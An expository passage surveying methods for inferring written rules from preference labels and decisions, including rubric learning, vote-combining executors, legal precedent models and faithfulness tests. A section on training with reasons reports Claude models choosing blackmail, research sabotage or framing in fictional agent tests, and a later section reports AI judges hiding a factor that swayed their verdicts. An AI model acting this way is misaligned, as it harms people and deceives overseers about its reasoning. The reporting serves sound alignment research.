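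Henneking and Beger made two sets of changes. The first asks for more general principles and keeps the candidate closest to the center of each cluster. The second also groups similar pairs beforehand and shows the model three at a time. On 500 test pairs with large differences in quality, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first set and 76.2% with both. On 500 ordinary pairs about harmlessness, it stayed between 60% and 61%. Adding the annotators' numerical ratings to the prompt raised accuracy on the pairs with large quality differences to 76.8%, about as much as both sets of changes did. These ratings include how much better one response was, which is lost when the pair is only labeled with the better response. Clifford and colleagues' version, ICAI+, revises a principle using the pairs it gets wrong.

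### Finding the differences before explaining the choices

A language model asked to explain preferences tends to propose familiar reasons. The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) postpones proposing reasons. It first identifies how the two responses in a pair usually differ, and uses the preference labels only at the end.

An embedding model turns each response in a pair into a long list of numbers, and the program subtracts one list from the other. The result contains information about how the responses differ, but people can't read it. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder converts it into 32 new numbers, only about four of them nonzero for each pair, and learns to reconstruct the original from them. Because so few numbers are available, each tends to represent one recurring difference, such as whether a response uses emojis.

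A language model names each feature by looking at five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the two responses. A second model uses only that description to judge which response has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues discard the feature if these judgments don't correlate significantly with its actual values. ICAI has no comparable check that a second reader would interpret a principle the same way.

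The labels come in with the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

Here *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and σ converts any number into a probability. The program estimates α, β and γ from the data. Detailed answers tend to be long, so without ℓ, a rule about detail could merely reflect a preference for length. If β is 0.4 and length is held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises a 50% chance of winning to about 60%.

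The method describes features of responses and estimates how much more or less often responses with each feature win. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, 13% of pairs differ in whether a response recommends off-the-beaten-path options, and the response that does so wins 7 percentage points less often than otherwise expected. A person still has to turn this into a principle, but can use the figures to see how much it would matter. The method can also report narrow features. One from PRISM, about giving substantive information on abortion, occurs in only 4% of pairs, and ICAI's usual threshold would delete it.

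Movva and colleagues tested how well a few readable features predict preferences in seven datasets. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that the first response won than to a random pair that it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also outperformed ICAI.

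Another test compared the features with annotators' written explanations, which the method had not used. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that at least one of the roughly four active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The 33.3% baseline is high enough to suggest that many explanations are vague or that the judge accepted loose matches, but the 27-point gap is good evidence that the features often capture something the annotators had noticed. Three outside researchers rated all 47 predictive features as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

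The first two steps also show what a dataset can't reveal. If both responses in every pair are polite, no number of labels will show whether people care about politeness. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these responses differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues. The way the responses are generated therefore limits which rules anyone can later infer, much as the clinic's four columns did. Developers can check how the responses differ before they pay for any labels.

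The method cannot infer a rule to prefer correct answers. Embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

### Auto-Rubric

Later methods also use written principles, as ICAI does, but choose them differently. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, first published as Auto-Rubric. A rubric is a criterion for grading responses and plays the same role as a principle in ICAI.

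For each pair, a language model proposes a rubric, and a judge uses it to choose between the responses. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. On human-labeled data, 86% of rubrics led the judge to the right response at first, and 96% did so by the ninth round.

To reduce the resulting pile, the program selects rubrics that differ from one another. It represents each as an embedding and measures a set *R* by its coding rate:

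C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|*R*|))

The columns of the matrix E are the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single rubric has a coding rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate unchanged, while adding an unrelated rubric raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The program keeps adding whichever rubric raises the rate most, and stops when new ones add almost nothing. In the main experiment, this happened after 70 preference pairs and about 60 rubrics. A language model then organized the rubrics under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

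ICAI tests every candidate rule on the whole dataset. Auto-Rubric requires each candidate to explain only the pair it came from, then selects for variety using the coding rate, which doesn't depend on the labels. A rubric can therefore pass both stages even if it contradicts most of the other labels.

It nevertheless did well on four benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better response. With the small model Qwen3-8B as judge, average accuracy was 84.60%, compared with 81.84% without rubrics. Xie and colleagues also ran ICAI, which scored effectively the same (84.45%). The lead over ICAI was larger with Qwen3-32B (86.26% against 83.54%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (88.85% against 87.75%), but ICAI was about one point ahead with Qwen3-14B.

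On one benchmark, the Qwen3-8B judge scored 74.4% without rubrics and 80.9% with rubrics from 70 pairs, while a reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible, but most of the judge's accuracy did not come from the rubrics. Rubrics extracted from another AI model's ratings worked almost as well as those from human labels. The five headings resemble what most people would write if asked to describe a good answer, so they are weak evidence that the method could recover the unusual policy of a particular institution.

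### Support Vector Rubrics

General criteria such as clarity, completeness and politeness are least useful when both responses in a pair meet them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks a language model what distinguishes the two responses instead of what makes a response good, and concentrates on pairs where it is hard to tell which response is better. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends only on the cases closest to it.

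The program collects the suggested criteria in a bank. A judge then applies each criterion *i* to both responses and produces a number *zᵢ* between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the first response does better. A small neural network, the selector, decides from the prompt how relevant each criterion is (*αᵢ*), and a learned weight *wᵢ* gives its general importance. The decision depends on the sign of

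F = Σ *αᵢwᵢzᵢ*

Suppose someone asks for a brief email. The first response sticks to the request, while the second is more complete and better organized. If the products *αᵢwᵢ* are 0.9 for sticking to the request, 0.2 for completeness and 0.3 for organization, and each *z* is at its extreme, then F = 1.25 × (0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 0.5, and the first response wins. With equal weights, the second would win because it is better on two of the three criteria.

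After fitting the weights, the program looks for pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, a language model also writes a plausible response that is worse than the preferred one. These cases produce new criteria, and the program deletes old ones that have become redundant or unimportant. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on about 36,600 preference pairs. The final bank held around 1,000 criteria, and the program uses six of them for each prompt.

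On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen to mislead judges, the same model scored as follows:

| Criteria the judge used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Criteria it wrote itself from the prompt | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| Criteria that people wrote for each prompt | 83.1% |

Most of the improvement depends on the criteria's weights. Weighting the six selected criteria equally reduced accuracy by 18.5 points, and asking the conventional question about what makes a response good reduced it by 9.3. The bank also achieved 77% to 82% accuracy with four other judges. This is stronger evidence of transfer than ICAI's results with different models, but a single AI model did all the judging during training, and any bias it has may have influenced the bank.

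The learned criteria and the ones people wrote were nearly equal in accuracy, but on 26.8% of the pairs, one set led to the right choice and the other to the wrong one. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the program found the rules people wrote. For example, when a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the learned criteria favored a tidy list of suggestions over the revised text, because none of them covered whether the response did what the user asked.

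The learned criteria were also weak on safety. On RubricBench's safety pairs, people's criteria led to the right choice 92.5% of the time and the learned ones 83.8%. On the safety pairs of two general benchmarks, the judge was less accurate with the learned criteria than with none, falling from 91.4% to 82.8% on one and from 83.3% to 72.4% on the other. An organization that adopted this bank for its overall accuracy would have made its safety decisions worse, and mistakes there may be the most harmful. It could read the six criteria behind any decision, but a neural network selects them, so the complete policy isn't a list that anyone could approve.

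### Democratic ICAI and the missing reasons

A single explanation for each label may miss conflicting considerations. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model take on several personas that debate why one response won, then derives principles from their competing reasons. Either a language model or a decision tree then applies the principles. A decision tree checks criteria in a fixed sequence, so it makes explicit how one criterion depends on another.

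On two collections of creative tasks, the method predicted preferences better on average than earlier methods based on principles or deliberation. Language models also preferred its constitutions, but this is weak evidence about the annotators, because the personas generate reasons that the annotators may never have considered. A debate can produce more varied candidate rules, but evidence for each rule must still come from the labels or the annotators.

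The results in the following table come from different data and measures, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Input | Form of rule | Selection criterion | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues) | 65 pairs in the main AlpacaEval test | Short list of principles | Correct minus wrong choices over all pairs | 66% of flipped labels, against 27% without a constitution |
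| What's In My Human Feedback? (Movva and colleagues) | Seven preference datasets | Described features with effect sizes | Accurate description, then effect on the label with length controlled | AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model |
| Auto-Rubric (Xie and colleagues) | 70 pairs | Criteria under five headings | Success on the original pair, then variety | 84.6% on four benchmarks, against 81.8% without rubrics |
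| Support Vector Rubrics (Sun and colleagues) | About 36,600 pairs | Weighted criteria, six per prompt | Ability to separate difficult pairs | 82.8%, against 83.1% for human-written criteria |
| Democratic ICAI (Kingslin and colleagues) | Pairs from creative tasks, plus a debate | Principles for a language model or decision tree | Competing reasons from the debate | Better average prediction than earlier principle-based methods |

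All five methods infer reasons that annotators could sometimes have given themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes Grounded Constitutional AI, which bases its principles on people's reasons and values. Participants compared one of its constitutions with one from ICAI. In 70 of the 102 responses, participants mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favored the grounded constitution. In 20 responses, participants favored ICAI's, half the time because they expected it to produce more direct answers. One participant said ICAI's constitution focused more on style.

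ICAI's constitution can be accurate despite that preference. Annotators who compare two harmless answers may choose by style, and a faithful summary of their choices would then consist of principles about style. The same people can still want a model to follow principles about safety and fairness that they had no chance to express in those comparisons.

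## How a list of rules becomes a decision

A list of principles doesn't determine how to decide when they conflict. Suppose someone has inferred three principles from preference pairs: prefer the response that gets its facts right, prefer the more polite one, and prefer the shorter one. In a new pair, response A is correct, while response B contains an error but is shorter and more polite. A majority vote picks B, two to one. But if correctness matched 80% of the past choices it applied to, and politeness and brevity matched 60% each, a rule that follows the most accurate principle picks A.

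Past accuracy can help decide between A and B, under strong assumptions. If A and B were equally likely to win beforehand and the three principles err independently, correctness, which has been right 80% of the time, multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Politeness and brevity, both right 60% of the time, each multiply the odds of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The combined odds are 4 to 2.25, which gives A a 64% chance. But if politeness and brevity had each been right 70% of the time, the odds would be 4 to 5.4, and B would have a 58% chance. So whether counting or priority works better depends on how accurate each principle has been. Independence is also doubtful for inferred principles, because lists often contain near-duplicates, such as "more polite" and "more courteous", which count one consideration twice.

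The clinic's rule avoids this problem because its two conditions can't conflict. Being assigned is enough for access, and so is being a doctor in an emergency. Principles in ordinary language often conflict, and then the outcome depends on the executor, which is the person, program or model that turns the list into one decision.

### Separating the list from its executor

In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters in a process with three roles. The discoverer, a language model, proposes principles from labeled pairs. The annotator, also a language model, applies each principle separately to each pair and records a vote for A, a vote for B, or "not applicable". The executor then makes the final choice.

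In ICAI, the executor is usually a language-model judge prompted with the whole constitution. Clifford and colleagues compared this judge with four executors that see only the votes:

- Majority vote counts the votes for each response.
- Priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training pairs.
- A decision tree checks the votes of a few principles in sequence.
- Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees.

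The experiments used three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six models, four from OpenAI and one each from Google and DeepSeek. For each of the 18 combinations, a program built a constitution of 30 principles one at a time, adding whichever most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. The table shows average results on new pairs for both ICAI's original principles and those from ICAI+, the refined version.

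| Executor | Correct, ICAI | Correct, ICAI+ | Agrees with judge, ICAI | Agrees with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's principles, the judge and majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the human label. Since the judge was right 3.8 percentage points more often overall, it alone must have been right on 15.2% of all pairs, and majority vote alone on 11.4%. The judge was therefore right in only 57% of the disagreements. An organization that kept its constitution but switched from one executor to the other would reverse more than a quarter of its decisions, while its accuracy would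 change by only 3.8 points.

The judge's lead doesn't show that it combines principles better. Where a principle is vague, a judge can apply its own standard of a good answer, and the choice is then wrongly credited to the constitution. The way the program selected principles also put majority vote at a disadvantage. Its accuracy was 69.5% on the training pairs and almost nine points lower on new ones, while the judge's fell by only two points.

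### When models read a principle differently

The votes depend on which model applies the principles. Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles from each discoverer and had all six models apply them. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair of responses 82.8% of the time. When both judged that it did, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is noise, because a model that repeated the task matched its own earlier votes only 80.5% of the time. Switching to a different model adds about eight percentage points to that disagreement. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for part of the gap. Its votes matched those of other models about 66% of the time, and without it the average rises to about 75%. The best-matched pair, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, agreed on only 79.9% of votes, though stronger models than these six now exist and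 may agree more often.

Different models also discover different principles. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini led to almost the same accuracy, 65.7% and 66.0%. But several of DeepSeek's leading principles were about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while several of GPT-4o-mini's were about practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

### What refinement improved

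ICAI+ changes only how the discoverer produces principles. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labeled pairs. With the most common settings, it discards a principle that applies to fewer than 2% of them, or that is right less than 55% of the time when it applies. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ shows the discoverer some pairs where the principle succeeded and some where it failed, and the discoverer rewrites the principle.

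The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One principle favors concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity or a simple format. Writing the exception into the principle settles one possible conflict in advance, so the executor has less to decide.

Majority vote's accuracy rose 3.9 points, nearly matching the judge's. Anyone who wants decisions they can check by hand can therefore count votes and lose almost no accuracy, at least on these datasets. The two executors also agreed more often, but they still differed on 21.6% of pairs. The judge was right on 52% of those, and majority vote on the rest.

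The judge gained only one point from refinement, which is within the margin of error. In one case that Clifford and colleagues examined closely, the refined principles applied to more pairs and were somewhat more accurate individually. These gains evidently don't carry over fully to the final decisions, since an accurate principle can still repeat what others on the list already cover. Refinement also didn't make principles much more portable between models. Agreement on votes rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, largely because of GPT-5.4-nano. Longer principles with exceptions are more precise, but they are also easier for a weak model to misread.

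Adding principles can also reduce accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, majority vote did worse once a constitution had more than 20 to 30 principles, because weak principles outvoted better ones.

### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

A person can follow a decision tree's path to every verdict, but Clifford and colleagues prove that trees are very inefficient at expressing a majority vote.

Suppose an odd number *d* of principles each vote for A or B. A decision tree checks one vote at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the verdict. If the tree reproduces majority vote exactly, every path to a leaf with verdict A must include at least (*d* + 1)/2 votes for A. Otherwise the unchecked votes could all be for B, and the verdict would be wrong.

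At most (*d* − 1)/2 votes are then left unseen, so a single leaf covers at most 2^((*d*−1)/2) combinations of votes. There are 2^*d* combinations in total, and A wins in half of them, which is 2^(*d*−1). The number of leaves with verdict A is therefore at least

2^(*d*−1) / 2^((*d*−1)/2) = 2^((*d*−1)/2)

The bound is two leaves for three principles, but it rises to 32,768 for 31 principles. A priority rule over 31 principles needs only 63 leaves, even if some principles don't apply to every pair, because the tree checks the principles in order of rank and stops at the first one that favors a response.

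A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to look like a priority list, whatever rule produced the data. In the experiments with refined principles, the trees agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%. If a small tree puts accuracy before politeness, that is weak evidence that the annotators did so. The proof applies only to trees, though. Majority vote itself can be explained in one sentence and applied by counting.

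### Priorities from decided cases

Priority vote ranks principles by their average accuracy over many pairs. Courts can establish priorities with a single decision, because some past decisions are binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts this practical authority with theoretical authority, which a decision has if the circumstances in which a court made it give good reason to think it correct. Most methods for inferring rules treat decisions as evidence, so enough contrary cases can outweigh any one of them, whereas a binding decision keeps its force even if later judges would have decided it differently.

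The philosopher John Horty developed the reason model to describe how precedents bind. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets it out formally. A factor is a fact that favors one side, and a reason is a set of factors that all favor the same side. Each case consists of the factors present (*X*), the reason the court gave (*R*) and the outcome. By deciding the case, the court ranks its reason above every opposing reason that was present. If *U* is a reason for the losing side and *V* is a reason for the winning side, then *V* outranks *U* whenever

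*U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". *V* may contain more than the court's own reason, because additional factors for the same side can only strengthen that side's case. A later court may reach any decision that doesn't contradict the existing rankings. A contradiction would occur if *U* outranked *V* and *V* also outranked *U*.

In the clinic's case 4, the supervisor let an unassigned doctor open a record in an emergency at night. Suppose the clinic counts being a doctor and an emergency as factors for access, and being unassigned, night-time and a patient's request to seal the record as factors against it. If the supervisor's reason was that a doctor needed the record in an emergency, case 4 establishes that

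{unassigned, night} < {doctor, emergency}

where < means "ranks below". Being unassigned and night-time each rank below {doctor, emergency} on their own as well. If the supervisor's reason was just that there was an emergency, the ranking is {unassigned, night} < {emergency}, which constrains more of the later decisions:

| Later request from an unassigned person | Reason in case 4: a doctor in an emergency | Reason in case 4: an emergency |
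|---|---|---|
| Doctor, day, emergency | Must allow | Must allow |
| Nurse, night, emergency | Open | Must allow |
| Doctor, night, no emergency | Open | Open |
| Doctor, night, emergency, sealed record | Open | Open |

The supervisor must grant the daytime request because the only argument against it is that the doctor is unassigned, and case 4 ranks that lower than the argument for access. A supervisor may still refuse access to the sealed record, because case 4 didn't involve a seal. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. The refusal leaves the ranking from case 4 intact and adds a new one, {doctor, emergency} < {sealed}, which binds later supervisors.

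When the clinic asked its supervisor to decide separating cases, the supervisor refused access to an unassigned nurse in an emergency at night. That refusal is consistent with the narrower reason but contradicts the broader one, unless the clinic also counts being a nurse as a factor against access. The clinic's original table has no column for reasons, so it can't show whether the supervisor broke a precedent. The reason model therefore doesn't recover priorities from outcomes alone. Someone has to record the reasons and decide which side each factor favors.

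In return, the precedent model identifies requests that past cases don't settle. Priority vote gives an answer whenever at least one principle applies, even if no past case compared the principles now in conflict. An executor based on precedent can answer "allow", "refuse" or "open", and the clinic could send every open request to a supervisor.

### Narrowing a precedent

The main objection is that courts sometimes rewrite the reasons given in earlier cases. Suppose the supervisor in case 4 had cited only the emergency, and a later supervisor wants to refuse an unassigned nurse. The later supervisor could argue that case 4 involved a doctor and so applies only to doctors in emergencies. Case 4 would then no longer settle the nurse's request.

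Judges do reason this way. Mullins gives the example of a British doctrine that made workers, not their employer, liable for injuries they caused to fellow workers. Before Britain abolished the doctrine, the House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier cases as covering only workers engaged in the same activity.

If judges may expand stated reasons without limit, they can make each one include all the factors that favored the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then gives the same results as the result model, in which only the facts and outcomes of past cases bind. Under the result model, case 4 requires access, whatever reason the supervisor gave for it, only if a new request has every factor that favored access in case 4 and no factor against access that case 4 lacked.

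Mullins replies that narrowing is a limited form of overruling. Distinguishing case 4 adds a ranking to the record, but narrowing it deletes one, because {unassigned, night} no longer ranks below {emergency} alone. So there is good reason to let only courts that may overrule a case narrow it. Even those courts must accept the old case's outcome and stay within its facts.

Other decisions can make narrowing harder. Suppose another supervisor has already relied on case 4 to admit an unassigned nurse, again because of an emergency. Narrowing case 4 to "a doctor in an emergency" would leave that decision unexplained. Anyone who narrows it that way has to explain why the two decisions rest on different reasons when both supervisors cited an emergency. Mullins thinks this is best understood as a demand for coherence, which makes selective narrowing look unprincipled but doesn't strictly forbid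 it.

The reply shows that narrowing a stated reason has drawbacks and that repeated use makes the reason harder to avoid. But it leaves much of the objection unanswered, because when judges are free to narrow earlier reasons, the wording of those reasons constrains them only informally. A clinic can avoid most of this difficulty by deciding in advance who may revise a recorded reason.

### Written policies and past decisions as instructions

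An executor may not need a rule, because a language model can also work directly from earlier decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. It contains 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had moderated, 1,000 similar ones that it had left alone, and 1,000 from verified organizations. The researchers labeled every post themselves, using Bluesky's definitions of nine kinds of harmful content.

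One set of prompts contained the written policy, about 3,000 words of definitions, principles and detailed rules. Another contained ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each kind of harm and ten safe posts. The measure was F1, an F-score that falls with both false alarms and missed posts. These are the scores on random posts, with the most typical examples of each harm in the second set of prompts:

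| Model | Written policy | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the random posts, or about 27, were unsafe. Gemini found two-thirds of them with either kind of prompt, and one more false alarm would account for the difference between 0.60 and 0.59. The two approaches nearly tied on this sample, but with so few unsafe posts, one could still have a moderate advantage.

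Using past decisions means the model has to process many additional images for every new post, which made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of Gemini. Most models did worse when given the past decisions most similar to the post in question, because they then flagged too many harmless posts, often as rude.

This comparison shows that a capable model can get about as much help from precedents as from a detailed policy. It doesn't show that precedents can replace rules, because the prompts with past decisions also included the definitions of each kind of harm. The two approaches also didn't have an equal chance, because the example labels came from Bluesky's moderation service, while the scores were based on the researchers' own labels, and the researchers considered about 16% of the moderated posts safe. Nobody derived the written policy from the examples, so we can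 learn little from the result about how well an inferred rule would do.

Even a detailed policy left room for interpretation. Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, usually gave the same label, but when their labels differed, they also tended to quote different parts of the policy. Gemma often labeled a post rude and quoted the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe and quoted the exceptions for harsh criticism or undirected crude language.

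*CHAIRO* (Mou and Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing inferred rules. Mou and Wu fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on moderation decisions with written reasoning. It scored an F1 of 83.9 out of 100 without explicit rules, and 84.7 with rules that another model had written, each from a single training case. The full method scored 89.2. It derives each rule from several similar cases, includes those cases in the training text and trains the model in two rounds. Single-case rules thus added only 0.8 points. The further 4.5 points may come from better rules, but the similar cases or the additional training could also explain them.

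### Training on cases and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option in 22% of tests. After they trained it on about 10,000 similar situations, using only responses in which the AI declined that option, the rate fell to 15%.

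For another dataset, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses, such as to oppose deception and act openly within established rules, and removed them before training. The AI declined in both datasets, but in this one its responses more often discussed its values and why the option was wrong. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so neither the action nor the amount of data can explain the difference. However, the added instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, so the stated reasons may not explain all of the reduction.

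Reasons also carried over to situations unlike those in training. In a much smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of refusals. The advice data also gave the best result on a broader audit of misaligned behavior, whereas training on the refusals didn't reduce misalignment on the researchers' separate audits. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

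This evidence is all about teaching a policy that already exists. Anthropic had written the constitution, and Claude was given that text or similar instructions when it produced the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues didn't try to recover reasons from decisions recorded without them, and they ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized Claude models. Their result is a good argument for the clinic to write down the supervisor's reason when each decision is made. If a language model supplies the reason years later, the same training could spread a wrong guess just as effectively.

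## Testing whether an inferred rule is faithful

A rule can predict decisions well without stating what drove them. Testing whether a rule is faithful requires first deciding what it should be faithful to. Suppose the clinic's managers want to give access to assigned staff, and to doctors in an emergency. The supervisor instead approves anyone whose face is familiar from the ward, which usually means assigned staff. A typing error has turned one refusal into an approval in the records, and a classifier the clinic trained on those records relies mainly on the time of day. Matching the managers' intent, the supervisor's practice, the records (including the error) or the classifier would therefore take four different rules.

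These targets need different evidence. To check a rule against the recorded labels, counting matches is enough. To learn the supervisor's reasons, someone would have to see what happens when a familiar nurse isn't assigned. To test whether a rule describes the classifier, anyone with access can run the classifier on as many invented requests as they like. Only the managers can explain what they intended. An investigator who suspects favoritism needs the rule about familiar nurses, even though nobody would want to enforce it.

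### Fidelity and accuracy

In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. The tree's accuracy is the share of test cases it classifies correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong.

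| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognizing promoters, a type of DNA sequence | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

Each case has two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore infer from the figures that the heart-disease tree repeated about 90% of the network's mistakes, while the promoter tree repeated only about 40%. A doctor would welcome a tree that corrects the network, but each correction makes the tree a less accurate description of what the network does.

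Fidelity in this sense is reconstruction accuracy with a network as the decider. It compares only verdicts, so a tree could have high fidelity and still use different features from the network. TREPAN has an advantage over methods that work from a fixed record because it can generate new cases and run the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question in the tree, which is more than any supervisor would answer.

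### A wrong rule that is right 90% of the time

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which is also the longer one in 90 pairs. The rule "prefer the longer answer" reproduces 90% of their labels. It fails on the other 10 pairs, where the more accurate answer is shorter, and only these pairs distinguish it from the rule "prefer the more accurate answer."

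Reading the ten failures is more informative than the 90% average. The annotators chose the more accurate answer in all ten, whereas careless mistakes would be scattered. An analyst who has considered only length may miss this pattern, count 90% as success, and blame the rest on careless annotators. The rule would also match about 90% of new pairs from the same source. A sample of 20 new pairs has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no separating pair, in which case the wrong rule would get a perfect score.

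### Held-out cases and planted rules

Testing a rule on cases that weren't used to infer it shows whether it holds beyond the original examples. If a language model applies the rule, the same model should also be tested without it, since the model may already share the annotators' preferences. On AlpacaEval's original labels, for instance, a model judge did slightly worse with an extracted constitution than without one.

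Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's decisions, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The same formula works for a rule. If a judge agrees with 80% of the labels on its own and 86% when given the rule, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A positive gain on new cases shows that the rule carries information about the decisions. A rule like "Prefer the longer answer" would also pass this test if the judge had no good way of choosing without it.

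Researchers can test the inference method itself by planting a known rule in the data and checking whether the method finds it. Findeis and colleagues did this with preferences such as cats over dogs. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses planted rules to show what a good score looks like. One language model labels texts according to an instruction. A second model sees only the labeled texts and writes an instruction that might have produced the labels. The first model then applies both instructions to new texts, and the researchers score how closely the two sets of labels match. Planted rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark, give a realistic maximum score. Shuffling the labels helps show what score the procedure would reach if there were no rule to find.

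A high score shows that the first model applied some rule that words can express, but that rule may not be the one in its instruction. Spangher and colleagues point out that a rule like "longer than the median" would carry over to new texts just as well. A method that finds planted rules may also fail on real ones, which are rarely as simple as checking for question marks.

### Asking the deciders

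If an inferred rule matches the explanations people gave for their choices, that is good evidence that the rule is faithful, provided nobody used those explanations to infer it. Movva and colleagues found such matches more often than chance would produce. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because people often make up explanations of their own behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for this finding.

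People may also follow a rule that contradicts some of the examples they have seen. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines puzzles in which participants infer a rule from a few examples. In one puzzle, the right rule turned the least common shape red and all the others blue. One participant's wrong answer fits a rule that picks out the rightmost object instead, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. The results are consistent with people settling for a rule that seems good enough without checking it against every example. A new supervisor who learned from a predecessor's cases may do the same, and a rule that fits all of those cases would then misdescribe how the new supervisor decides.

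Language models that act as judges can omit from their stated reasons a factor that changed their verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of responses, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", and then swapped them. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. All six judges were older models, so current ones may behave differently. A rule inferred from GPT-4o's stated reasons would nonetheless have left out a factor that often decided the outcome.

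The share of stated reasons rated faithful also depends on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three methods on the same 10,276 cases in which something had influenced a model's answer. A search for key phrases rated 74.4% of the explanations faithful. Adding language-model judges to the search raised this to 82.6%, while a separate judge with a stricter standard rated 69.7% faithful.

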